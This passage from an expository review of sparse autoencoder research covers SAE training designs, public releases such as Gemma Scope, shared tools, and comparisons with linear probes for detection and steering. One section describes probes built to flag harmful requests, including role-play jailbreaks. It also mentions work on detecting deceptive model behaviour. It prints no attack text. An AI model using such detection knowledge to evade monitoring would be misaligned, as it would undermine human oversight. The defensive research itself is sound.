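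Both figures describe the same SAE, and they look so different because setting the residual stream to zero greatly increases a model's loss. If a model's normal loss is 2 and zeroing raises it to 12, an SAE that raises it to 2.18 recovers 98.2% of the difference, but a rise of 0.18 could easily cancel the benefit of a great deal of training. Gao and colleagues preferred the comparison with training compute because it at least gives the loss a meaningful unit.

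Even with a better unit, a plot of error against L0 can only rank SAEs. It can show that one design explains 72% of the variance and another 70% at the same L0, but not whether either is good enough. That depends on whether the user wants a complete inventory of features or only some leads to investigate.

Ranking dictionaries by sparsity and reconstruction can also mislead. Gao and colleagues pointed out that an infinitely large dictionary with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving every possible activation its own latent. It would rank best on the plot but reveal nothing about the model's structure. Real dictionaries are far from this extreme, but a dictionary's score can improve in a similar way when frequent combinations of features get their own latents.

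Researchers at both companies acknowledged in their papers that the metric was a proxy. They kept using it because it took little compute and they had no agreed alternative. DeepMind's team later regretted relying on it so much.

### JumpReLU

DeepMind's answer to TopK came in July 2024. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each latent its own learned threshold θ. If π_i is the value that the encoder computes for latent i, then:

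$$z_i = \pi_i\,H(\pi_i - \theta_i), \qquad L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

H is 1 when its input is positive and 0 when it is negative, and the last term counts the active latents. Suppose the encoder gives a latent a value of 2 when its feature is present, but sometimes 0.4 when the feature is absent. An ordinary encoder can remove these false activations by lowering the bias by 0.4, but that also reduces the correct value to 1.6. A threshold of 0.5 removes them and leaves the 2 unchanged. The penalty doesn't shrink activations either, because each active latent adds λ to the loss whatever its strength.

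The thresholds are hard to train because a tiny change in θ usually leaves the loss on a given token unchanged, so the gradient is zero. The average loss over many tokens does change, because a few encoder values lie close enough to θ for the change to switch their latents on or off. The training method therefore uses only values in a narrow window around θ. For these, it compares the reconstruction error that switching the latent off would add with the sparsity penalty λ that it would remove, and adjusts the threshold accordingly.

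DeepMind compared JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on 8 billion tokens from Gemma 2 9B. At the same L0, JumpReLU reconstructions damaged the model's predictions less than Gated ones did, and about as much as TopK ones or slightly less. DeepMind called the design a "mild improvement", which seems right. Five raters found latents from the three designs similarly interpretable. DeepMind later used JumpReLU in Gemma Scope, its large public release of SAEs.

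Some of the gain may have come from latents that are active on over 10% of tokens, which tend to be harder to interpret. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more of these. They made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 latents, but with under 100 latents active at once, even a few dozen can take up a noticeable part of the code. The team thought a modified loss could remove them, but suspected that this might move JumpReLU's curve back towards that of Gated SAEs.

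The paper described the science of evaluating SAEs as "still in its infancy" and called for tests closer to practical uses.

### BatchTopK

TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, regardless of how much there is to represent, and Gao and colleagues had already suggested fixing only the average. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) presented a simple way to do this. (Neel Nanda, who had replicated Anthropic's first results, was by then at DeepMind.) The SAE pools the latent strengths from a batch of B tokens, keeps the B × k largest and sets the rest to zero. The average L0 is still k, but in the paper's tests some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80.

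Under this rule, a token's code depends on the other tokens in its batch, which would be awkward when the SAE is in use. After training, a single fixed threshold for all latents therefore replaced the rule. It was estimated by averaging the smallest activation the rule kept in each of many batches.

BatchTopK reconstructed better than TopK on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. Compared with JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B, it had lower reconstruction error at every k tested, but it did less damage to the model's predictions only at k = 16, the sparsest setting. The paper didn't test interpretability, on the grounds that the latents should resemble those of TopK. BatchTopK is nevertheless still used, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it for every SAE.

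Choosing k is still risky. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment on synthetic data with 128 known features, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them at k = 20 but only 23.4% at k = 50. A higher k normally lowers the reconstruction error, so the error alone would be a poor guide to choosing k.

### Matryoshka SAEs

All of these designs reward an SAE for using few latents, which can encourage a fault called absorption. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for female names and a separate one for "Lily". The "Lily" latent's direction can include the general direction for female names, so the SAE can leave the general latent inactive on "Lily" and use one fewer latent. Someone who reads the general latent as "female names" would then be wrong about "Lily". Larger dictionaries provide more opportunities for absorption.

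Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the reconstruction term instead of the sparsity rule. They put the latents in a fixed order and choose several sizes, such as the first 2,048, the first 6,144 and so on up to all 65,536. Each of these nested groups has to reconstruct the activation without help from later latents:

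$$L = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert^2$$

M is the set of sizes, and x̂₁:ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. The full loss also includes the AuxK term for dead latents. If the "Lily" latent comes late in the order, the early groups must reconstruct "Lily" without it, so the general latent has to stay active.

The absorption rate measures how often latents for the first letter of a word fail to activate when they should. On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents, it was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for BatchTopK. Matryoshka SAEs also isolated individual concepts better than six other designs on SAEBench, a public set of tests whose reliability was later questioned. Most of the Matryoshka scores held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, while those of other designs often fell.

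The new design did slightly worse on reconstruction, the usual measure, however. It explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues expected worse reconstruction, since the nested groups prevent the SAE from saving latents through absorption. They accepted it in exchange for better latents, and argued that faults many had thought fundamental came from a short-sighted training objective. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the nested groups still do not guarantee that the same useful latents will reappear when researchers retrain the SAE or change its sparsity.

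## What released weights and shared software did for uptake

Most groups that might have used these designs could not afford to train SAEs across a whole modern model. From early 2024, companies and independent researchers released the weights of SAEs they had trained. A small group of people, many of them working on several projects at once, also built free software for loading, browsing and testing these SAEs.

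### What it costs to cover a whole model

An SAE reads activations from one place in one model. To follow a computation through the model, a researcher needs SAEs for every layer, and often for several places within each layer. For each place, someone has to run the model on billions of tokens, store the activations or recompute them as needed, and train several SAEs to get different levels of sparsity. Steering vectors and linear probes take far less compute to make.

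*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports how much disk space Google DeepMind used to store activations for training SAEs on its Gemma 2 models. The activations from a single place in Gemma 2 9B, for 8 billion tokens, filled about 100 tebibytes, or roughly 14 kilobytes per token. The whole project stored about 20 pebibytes (more than 22 million gigabytes). The team calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at least ten times less than running the model once more to regenerate them. Storing them also let the team retrain SAEs with different settings. A group without that much disk space can compute activations during training instead, but it must recompute them for every new run.

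Reading the data was another bottleneck. An SAE is so small that it processes activations faster than ordinary storage can supply them. Training one on Gemma 2 9B without delays required reading more than a gibibyte of activations per second. The team built servers that let several training runs share the same stream of data.

Training a single SAE took fairly little computing power by comparison. The team reports 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 activations for an SAE with 131,000 latents, using eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes about a day. But the main release contained more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the versions with different sparsity, and more than 30 million latents, many of which probably overlap. In total, the project used over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. A university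 group could perhaps have trained an SAE for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, but hardly the whole set.

### What Gemma Scope contained

Google DeepMind released these SAEs as Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024. For Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the release covers three places in every layer: the output of the attention heads, which move information between tokens; the output of the MLP, the layer's block of neurons; and the residual stream. Each place has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents in the 2B model, which has 26 layers, and about 16,000 and 131,000 in the 9B model, which has 42. For the 27B model, the release covers only the residual stream in three of the 46 layers.

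The release offered a wider range of dictionary sizes at one middle layer of each smaller model. For the residual stream at layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, researchers can choose from seven sizes, from 16,000 latents to about a million. The team wanted to help others study how latents split as dictionaries grow. The release also included a set of transcoders for the 2B model and a few SAEs for the chat version of the 9B model.

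The SAEs for the original 9B model also worked fairly well on its chat version. Running the chat model on their reconstructions hurt its predictions only slightly more than running it on reconstructions from SAEs trained on the chat model itself, though they compared less well on a direct measure of reconstruction error. Researchers could therefore use one set of SAEs for both versions, at least for some purposes.

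Anyone who used the weights also inherited DeepMind's training choices. Lieberum and colleagues tested the SAEs on different kinds of text and found that they did worst on a multilingual dataset, probably because the training text was mostly English. The team had also excluded the special tokens that mark the start and end of each text, so a user who includes them is testing an SAE on a kind of activation that was absent from its training data.

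### Releases before and after

The first widely shared SAEs were for GPT-2 small. In early 2024, the independent researcher Joseph Bloom released SAEs for its residual stream at every layer. In June, OpenAI released SAEs for the same model, along with training code and the paper by Gao and colleagues. The SAEs that had attracted the most attention, those for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, were much less useful to outsiders, who could not access either model's internal activations.

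In October 2024, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University released *Llama Scope*, a suite of SAEs for Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B. Like DeepMind, the team trained SAEs at several places in each layer, because tracing a computation often requires SAEs at more than one place. EleutherAI released TopK SAEs for the same model, and the company Goodfire released an SAE for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B.

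DeepMind released a second suite on 19 December 2025, nine months after its interpretability team had cut back its own research on SAEs. It covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports that the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first suite, and training more than a trillion parameters. The company believed the release was the largest of open interpretability tools by an AI lab.

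The accompanying paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), describes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of all five models. For the chat versions, the team further trained the original models' SAEs on chat responses. They also trained several kinds of dictionary that read or write at more than one layer. The computation for these normally grows with the square of the number of layers. The team made that growth roughly linear by adapting code from Leo Gao, first author of the OpenAI paper, so shared software helped even one of the largest companies. The team wrote that they were "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures" and more interested in applications such as debugging strange behaviour.

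The largest new suite of 2026 came from Alibaba's Qwen team. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which Alibaba Cloud dates to April, contains 544 SAEs, all on the residual stream. It covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with two sets of SAEs for each model. The Qwen team presented the SAEs as tools for steering models, choosing training data and improving training, whereas DeepMind had first offered its SAEs mainly for research.

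Some researchers still had to train their own SAEs. Six of the seven Qwen-Scope models are base models, which have not been trained to chat. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore presented SAEs for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models. These were trained on public text, because outsiders cannot obtain the text used to train Qwen-Scope or either Gemma Scope suite and so cannot reproduce those SAEs exactly.

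| Suite | Released | Models | Places within a layer | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | July 2024 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, three layers of 27B | Residual stream, attention, MLP; transcoders for 2B | Private |
| Llama Scope | October 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B | Residual stream, attention, MLP; transcoders | Public (SlimPajama) |
| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Gemma 3, five sizes | Residual stream, attention, MLP; transcoders | Private for the base models |
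| Qwen-Scope | April 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Residual stream | Private |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAEs | June 2026 | Chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Public (FineWeb-Edu) |

### From weights to experiments

To use released weights, a researcher has to load them, attach them to the right place in the model, and find out what the latents respond to. Shared software let researchers do each of these steps with a few lines of code or on a web page.

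SAELens, a Python library, downloads an SAE's weights and prepares them for use once a researcher gives it the names of the release and the SAE. It can also train new SAEs. SAELens' *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* names Joseph Bloom and David Chanin as its maintainers. DeepMind also adopted the library. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the page for one set of Gemma Scope 2 weights, gives instructions that use SAELens. It advises most users to start with a dictionary of 64,000 or 256,000 latents, of which about 30 to 60 are active at once.

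Samuel Marks and colleagues wrote another library, dictionary_learning, mainly for training sparse autoencoders, and other projects have built on their code. With a shared training library, a researcher with a new design can change one part of the existing code and train older designs the same way for comparison.

Neuronpedia is a website for looking at latents. Each latent's page shows the texts that activate it most strongly, a written description, and the words it makes more or less likely. Users can search the descriptions, type in their own text to see which latents respond, or use a latent to steer a model. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* says its tools need "no setup and no GPU", so a reader without a suitable graphics card can try a steering experiment.

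*Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) recounts that Lin created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference work on the neurons of GPT-2 small. It then became a game in which players submitted more than 10,000 explanations of what neurons responded to, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. The game served only one narrow research question, and in early 2024, under Bloom's direction, Lin closed it and began building tools for SAE researchers. He made the code public in March 2025 so that others could run their own copies or add features.

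*SAEBench* (2025) is the shared testing tool. Adam Karvonen and Can Rager led the project, which adapted training code from dictionary_learning to train SAEs of several designs, then ran the same tests on all of them. Researchers can browse the results on Neuronpedia. Before this, groups proposing a design usually trained their own versions of competing designs and chose their own tests, which made results hard to compare across papers. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) calls SAEBench the de facto standard but finds serious problems with some of its tests.

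These tools depended on a few people. Bloom released the early GPT-2 SAEs, helped direct Neuronpedia, maintained SAELens and worked on SAEBench. Lin built Neuronpedia and the results browser for SAEBench. Neel Nanda, who led the DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope, also helped supervise SAEBench. This overlap made it easy to keep the tools compatible, but it meant that many of the people who decided how to measure SAEs were also building or studying them.

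The money came from companies and from funders concerned about risks from AI. Google paid for both Gemma Scope suites. *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* credits the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable grantmaker, with a year of funding. In October 2026, Neuronpedia also listed Open Philanthropy, Anthropic and several smaller funders among its supporters. A nonprofit called Decode raises money for both Neuronpedia and SAELens. The funding for these tools was surely tiny compared with the cost of training Gemma Scope, but without such tools far fewer people could have used the weights.

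### Counting the users

All this shows that SAEs became widely available, which is not the same as being widely used. The available counts of use are poor.

SourcePulse, which tracks software projects, listed the SAELens library as having 1,220 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in February 2026. A star is a bookmark, so someone may star a library without ever installing it, and many regular users never star anything. The figure suggests a healthy audience for a specialised research tool, but it doesn't show how many people used the library to train or study an SAE.

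Downloads would be a somewhat better measure, but the main page for Gemma Scope 2 on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the weights, is marked "Downloads are not tracked". That page only links to the weights, which are in many separate collections. Adding up the collections' downloads would count a researcher repeatedly if she used several models.

Neuronpedia's figures are larger, but they measure what the site holds. When Lin opened its code on 31 March 2025, the site covered 11 models and more than 60 million latents and similar items. In October 2026 it listed 40 models, but its search page advertised just over 50 million latents and vectors. The two totals probably count different things, so they don't show that the collection shrank. The list of models counts base and chat versions separately and includes some models listed for methods other than SAEs.

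Citations are no easier to interpret, because a paper may cite *Gemma Scope* only as background. There seems to be no public count of papers that used its SAEs. Lamsiyah and colleagues surveyed 138 studies, so a sizeable literature existed by 2026, but that total does not show how many papers relied on released weights. Google DeepMind's December 2025 announcement gives three examples of research that the first suite made possible: work on hallucination, secrets that a model knows but does not reveal, and training safer models. The company chose these examples itself, and they could be a small or a large share of the useful work.

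Researchers outside the large companies therefore did use SAEs, but nobody can reliably measure how widely. It is easier to examine how the releases changed the research, because individual papers explain which SAEs they used and why.

### Cheaper entry

*CE-Bench* (2025) offers direct evidence that released SAEs made some research cheaper. The paper tested a new measure of interpretability on 93 already trained SAEs from SAELens and SAEBench, and reports that this avoided the substantial cost of training. Using these SAEs also allowed it to compare its scores with SAEBench's on the same SAEs, which would have been harder with a new set.

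Researchers could also build new methods on released SAEs. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) left an existing SAE unchanged and slightly retrained the language model around it, so that the model's performance would drop less when it ran on the SAE's reconstructions. They tested this on Gemma Scope SAEs of different sizes, sparsity levels and positions in the model. If the three researchers had needed to train all of those SAEs first, they might well have run a much narrower test.

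Good software also made it easier to start working with SAEs, since one person with some computing power could evidently train them for a few layers. By October 2026, Neuronpedia hosted SAEs that individual researchers had trained for much newer models, including one for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Chanin alone had contributed sets for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and others. The big suites mattered most for work that needed many SAEs at once, such as tracing a computation through every layer or comparing dictionaries of many sizes.

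### Concentration on a few models

Free SAEs for one model give researchers a reason to study that model, whether or not it is the best one for their question. Google DeepMind (2024) wanted this, and wrote in its July 2024 announcement that it hoped to make Gemma 2 "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research".

Many later studies used Gemma 2, especially the smallest version, Gemma 2 2B. Bussmann and colleagues tested BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on it. Chanin's audit of SAEBench used a Gemma Scope SAE from layer 12 of the same model to measure how much scores vary when researchers repeat a test. He then trained 16 new SAEs on that layer to see whether the tests could distinguish better SAEs from worse ones. Gemma Scope offers the most dictionary sizes at layer 12, so researchers who start there have the most earlier work to compare with. On Neuronpedia, 30 of the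 40 models listed in October 2026 were from the Gemma or Qwen families.

Using the same model makes results easier to compare, but researchers may mistake a peculiarity of one model, or even of one layer, for a general fact about SAEs. Chanin partly guarded against this by repeating the first part of his audit on three other SAEs from different model families, but the new SAEs had no such check.

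The releases probably did not cause the concentration, though. Before Gemma Scope, most open work used GPT-2 small or Pythia, which were cheap to run and had public weights. A researcher with limited money will choose a small model anyway, and Gemma 2 2B is small. Gemma Scope may mainly have moved researchers from one set of convenient models to a newer and more capable one, which would be an improvement.

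### Faster criticism

Critics could also test the released SAEs. In early 2025, about six months after Gemma Scope appeared, Kantamneni and colleagues used its SAEs to compare sparse probes with ordinary ones. AxBench, a Stanford benchmark for steering and concept detection, also used Gemma Scope SAEs. In both studies, simpler methods usually did better.

Using DeepMind's weights made these results harder to dismiss. If the critics had trained their own SAEs, defenders could plausibly have argued that they had done it badly, because the method has so many settings to get right. That objection is much weaker when the SAEs come from a leading team that used a fifth as much compute as it took to train GPT-3. It still has some force, because even a leading team can make poor choices. DeepMind later said that the Matryoshka technique used in Gemma Scope 2 corrects certain flaws researchers had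 found in the first suite.

DeepMind had asked for this kind of scrutiny in the Gemma Scope paper, which listed among its open problems comparing SAEs with "fair baselines" on practical tasks and checking whether they find a model's true concepts. The shared tools then incorporated some of the critics' work. SAEBench added a test based on the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, with 113 datasets instead of the five in SAEBench's earlier version. Neuronpedia added AxBench's concepts so that users could browse them alongside SAE latents.

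Released weights also let critics test many SAEs at once. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured reconstruction error in 44 released SAEs, including ones from Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI, and in six more from Qwen-Scope. The weights alone did not let outsiders fully reproduce the conditions under which the Qwen-Scope SAEs were supposed to work, because the Qwen team had removed unusually large activations before training and had not published the exact cutoff.

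It is harder to establish whether criticism came sooner. Kantamneni's and the Stanford group's comparisons each needed only a few SAEs, and researchers able to run large experiments on Gemma 2 could probably have trained those themselves, though it would have taken perhaps only weeks longer.

### The missing comparison case

Gemma Scope's effect on uptake is hard to isolate. Its release came two months after Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet had brought SAEs to wide attention and less than two months after OpenAI's paper on GPT-4. Any of the three could have led to a rise in SAE studies in late 2024, and interest was already growing before them.

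Comparing similar models with and without released SAEs would help show how release affected uptake, but developers didn't choose at random which models to cover. DeepMind and Alibaba each covered their own models, and the Fudan team chose a Llama model that was already popular. The models that received suites would probably have attracted more research than the others even if no suites had existed.

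Transcoders come closest to a natural experiment on whether released weights increase uptake. The first Gemma Scope provided them for Gemma 2 2B but not for the 9B model. In May 2025, Anthropic released free software for tracing a model's computations through transcoders. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the software as a collaboration with Decode Research. Neuronpedia hosts the interactive version, and the example on its front page uses Gemma 2 2B. This is consistent with the idea that researchers choose models for which transcoders have already been released. But the 2B model also takes much less compute to run than the 9B one, which alone might explain its use in a public demonstration.

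## How sparse autoencoders fared against simpler methods

Several groups compared SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests, steering a model's output and removing dangerous knowledge from a model. The simpler methods usually performed better, and some results that had favoured SAEs looked weaker when researchers improved the baselines.

### What a fair comparison needs

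An SAE latent that detects 95% of harmful requests is not useful if a simpler method detects 99% of them. For a fair comparison, researchers need to give the baseline the same information as the SAE, including the same activations and labelled examples, and put similar effort into tuning it.

The usual measure of detection in these studies is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen positive example, such as a harmful request, a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Pairing each of 100 harmful requests with each of 100 harmless ones makes 10,000 pairs, and a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 ranks about 500 of them in the wrong order.

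### Why sparse probes looked promising

A linear probe has one weight for each dimension of the activation, so thousands in a model like Gemma 2 9B. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describe two ways such a probe can go wrong. It can learn noise, meaning patterns that hold by chance in the training examples but not elsewhere, though enough data mostly prevents this. It can also learn a spurious correlation, which holds throughout the original dataset but has nothing to do with the concept. For instance, if all the harmless prompts in a dataset are questions and all the harmful ones are commands, a probe may learn to detect question marks.

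Testing the probe on more examples from the same dataset won't reveal this mistake, because the pattern holds there too. Researchers have to test the probe on data from a different source, called shifted or out-of-distribution data.

Smith and colleagues expected sparse probes to outperform linear probes on shifted data. They assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and that a good SAE would represent each with one latent or a small cluster of them. A probe limited to a few of these latents would then be less likely to learn subtle, irrelevant patterns. They didn't expect sparse probes to do better on the original distribution, where a linear probe trained with plenty of labels is hard to beat.

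### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

The team trained probes on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of the model, to recognise prompts in which the user wanted the model to do something harmful, whether or not it would have refused.

The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a public safety test, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions. The team added jailbreaks, which are text meant to get round a model's refusals, to some of the harmful prompts. Most were role-play instructions. The team also reworded some prompts to keep the alarming text but make the request harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained.

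The shifted test used other datasets, including one of requests that look toxic but aren't. It also included jailbreaks and harmless rewordings that were absent from training. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples from the same distribution and 3,850 shifted examples.

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the shifted data. A probe that used a single SAE latent did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. Sparse probes with about 20 latents fitted the training data and did almost perfectly on new examples from the same distribution but, contrary to the team's prediction, were distinctly worse on the shifted data.

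The SAEs may have done worse than the linear probe because of the text they were trained on. The Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model had been trained on ordinary documents formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's own replies. Smith and colleagues trained them further on chat data, which closed about half the gap. They also tried training new SAEs entirely on chat data and resetting some of the latents before the extra training, but neither did consistently better.

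They then trained ordinary linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions, which contain everything the SAEs kept, to test whether information about harmful intent had survived. On the training and validation data, the AUROC fell by no more than 0.0024 compared with probes on the original activations. On the shifted data, it fell by 0.048 with the original SAEs and by 0.039 with the SAEs trained further on chat. A drop of 0.048 means that a probe that had misranked about one in 1,000 pairs of harmful and harmless examples now misranks about one in 20.

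This experiment could not have shown a clear win for SAEs, because the linear probe scored 0.999, which left almost nothing to improve. It also tested only one concept in one model, and the team suspected that the setup was too noisy to distinguish between the versions of chat training. Smith and colleagues called the result disheartening but did not think it was enough on its own to justify changing direction. They also cited work by Apollo Research in which linear probes outperformed SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

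The linear probes had also benefited from the SAEs. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team then found that only the Alpaca data contained questions, and they removed this and other formatting differences before the final tests. Otherwise, the linear probes would presumably have learned the same shortcut and done worse on the shifted data.

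But the question-mark latent is also evidence against the original argument for sparse probes. A spurious correlation can have its own latent, and a probe limited to a few latents may well rely on that one.

### 113 datasets and harder conditions

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. They mainly used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

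"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful? A Case Study in Sparse Probing" tested what a researcher would gain by adding SAE probes to existing methods. For each task, the team trained five standard kinds of classifier on the model's activations, chose the best on validation data, and measured its AUROC on separate test data. They then repeated the process with SAE probes among the candidates. Choosing on validation data avoids the common mistake of trying dozens of SAEs and reporting whichever does best on the test data, a result that may be luck.

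In the easiest condition, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the validation data favoured an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks. Average performance on the test data nevertheless fell slightly. This was no great surprise, since a linear probe with that much data has little need of an SAE's help. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried four harder conditions:

- Scarce data, with as few as two training examples.
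- Unbalanced classes, with positive examples making up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the data.
- Wrong labels, with up to half of the training labels flipped.
- Shifted data, such as the same task in another language.

Adding SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any level of data scarcity or class imbalance. Validation scores are unreliable for choosing a method when labels are wrong or the data have shifted, so the team compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear probe. The SAE probe had no advantage with wrong labels and often did worse on the eight shifted datasets.

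One of the shifted tasks was to tell whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". A single latent did this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the team translated the sentences into French. The latent did not activate on the French phrase, although a reader who had seen only its English examples would have thought it represented living rooms.

Newer SAE designs reconstructed activations better at the same sparsity, but they did not clearly make better probes. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs, from Anthropic's original to the Matryoshka SAE, and found a slight upward trend in probe performance that was not statistically significant. They also found that, among SAEs with dictionaries of the same size, those with more active latents made better probes, so the sparser codes designers had aimed for were a disadvantage in probing.

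The choice of layer may have favoured the baselines. The team ran the tests at layer 20 because the baselines did best there. The model might represent some of the concepts more cleanly at another layer, and a linear probe can still work at a poor layer by combining many weakly related directions, whereas a sparse probe can't. This probably made the SAE probes perform somewhat worse, but it seems unlikely to have changed the overall result.

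### An early win and a stronger baseline

Anthropic's *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024) had earlier reported that SAE probes were slightly better than linear probes at detecting misuse related to biology.

Anthropic's researchers built probes that used the whole prompt. They took each latent's highest strength on any token, a step called max-pooling, and trained a classifier on the results. This can help when the evidence is in the middle of a prompt, where a probe that reads only the last token may miss it. For the baseline, they took the highest value of each coordinate of the activations. This may have put the baseline at a disadvantage, because the residual stream's coordinates have no special status, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that pooling them this way worked poorly.

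They built a better baseline by letting the probe learn which tokens to use:

$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_{r} e^{x_r \cdot q}}$$

Here x_t is the activation at token t, and the probe learns two vectors, q and v. q determines the weight a_t that each token gets, and v determines each token's score. The final score s is the weighted average of the token scores.

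SAE probes on the last token's latents beat the baselines on only 2.2% of datasets. When the team switched to max-pooled latents but kept the last-token baseline, the SAE probes won on 19.6%. That result alone would have suggested that SAEs have an advantage when information is spread across a prompt. The figure fell to 8.7% after the team added a pooled baseline and used validation data to choose between the pooled and last-token versions of both methods.

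Kantamneni and colleagues did not have Anthropic's dataset, which could be one of the minority on which SAE probes do outperform the baselines. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) later also reported that SAE probes beat the baselines on safety-related data, but they compared SAE probes that used many tokens with baselines that used only one.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts, 500 for each of two layers per model, came from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept was supposed to have a matching latent. A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept. The detection test also included difficult negatives, such as texts that use a related word in a different sense.

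The steering test measured how well each method could make the model include a concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is 0 if any rating is 0, so a fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignored the instruction would score 0. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half.

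| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the paper's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |

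SAEs did badly on detection when Wu and colleagues chose latents by their descriptions. When they used the training examples to choose the latent that best detected the concept, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of the problem was that the descriptions were poor. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that Neuronpedia's automated descriptions often focus on particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Still, 0.695 is the more relevant figure for someone who has no labels and has to rely on the descriptions.

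A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, about as well as the better-chosen latents. The detection test was evidently so easy that a method hardly needed access to the model's internal activity, so it is fairly weak evidence about which method would best detect something subtle, such as deception.

Bad descriptions don't explain the steering results as easily, because choosing the latents with labels didn't improve those results. The difference between average activations, which takes very little compute, steered better than SAEs, and prompting did far better than either. SAEs did steer better than linear probes. A probe's direction only has to separate two groups of examples, so pushing activations along it may not change the model's output as intended.

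Prompting is a hard baseline to beat because developers train chat models to follow instructions. It is still the right baseline when the goal is only to make a model mention a topic such as baseball. Steering would be more valuable where prompting fails, for instance if a user could override the prompt, but this test did not cover such cases.

### Choosing latents by their effects

A latent can respond to a concept without making the model produce it. Arad and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed choosing latents for steering by an output score, which estimates a latent's effect on the model's text.

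Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used this score in a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They ran Gemma 2 9B on posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums and looked for latents whose activity matched users' tags, such as "baseball". They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts, kept only latents with high output scores, and took the 50 best pairs of latents and tags. Steering with these latents came close to AxBench's reference score for LoRA but did worse than prompting.

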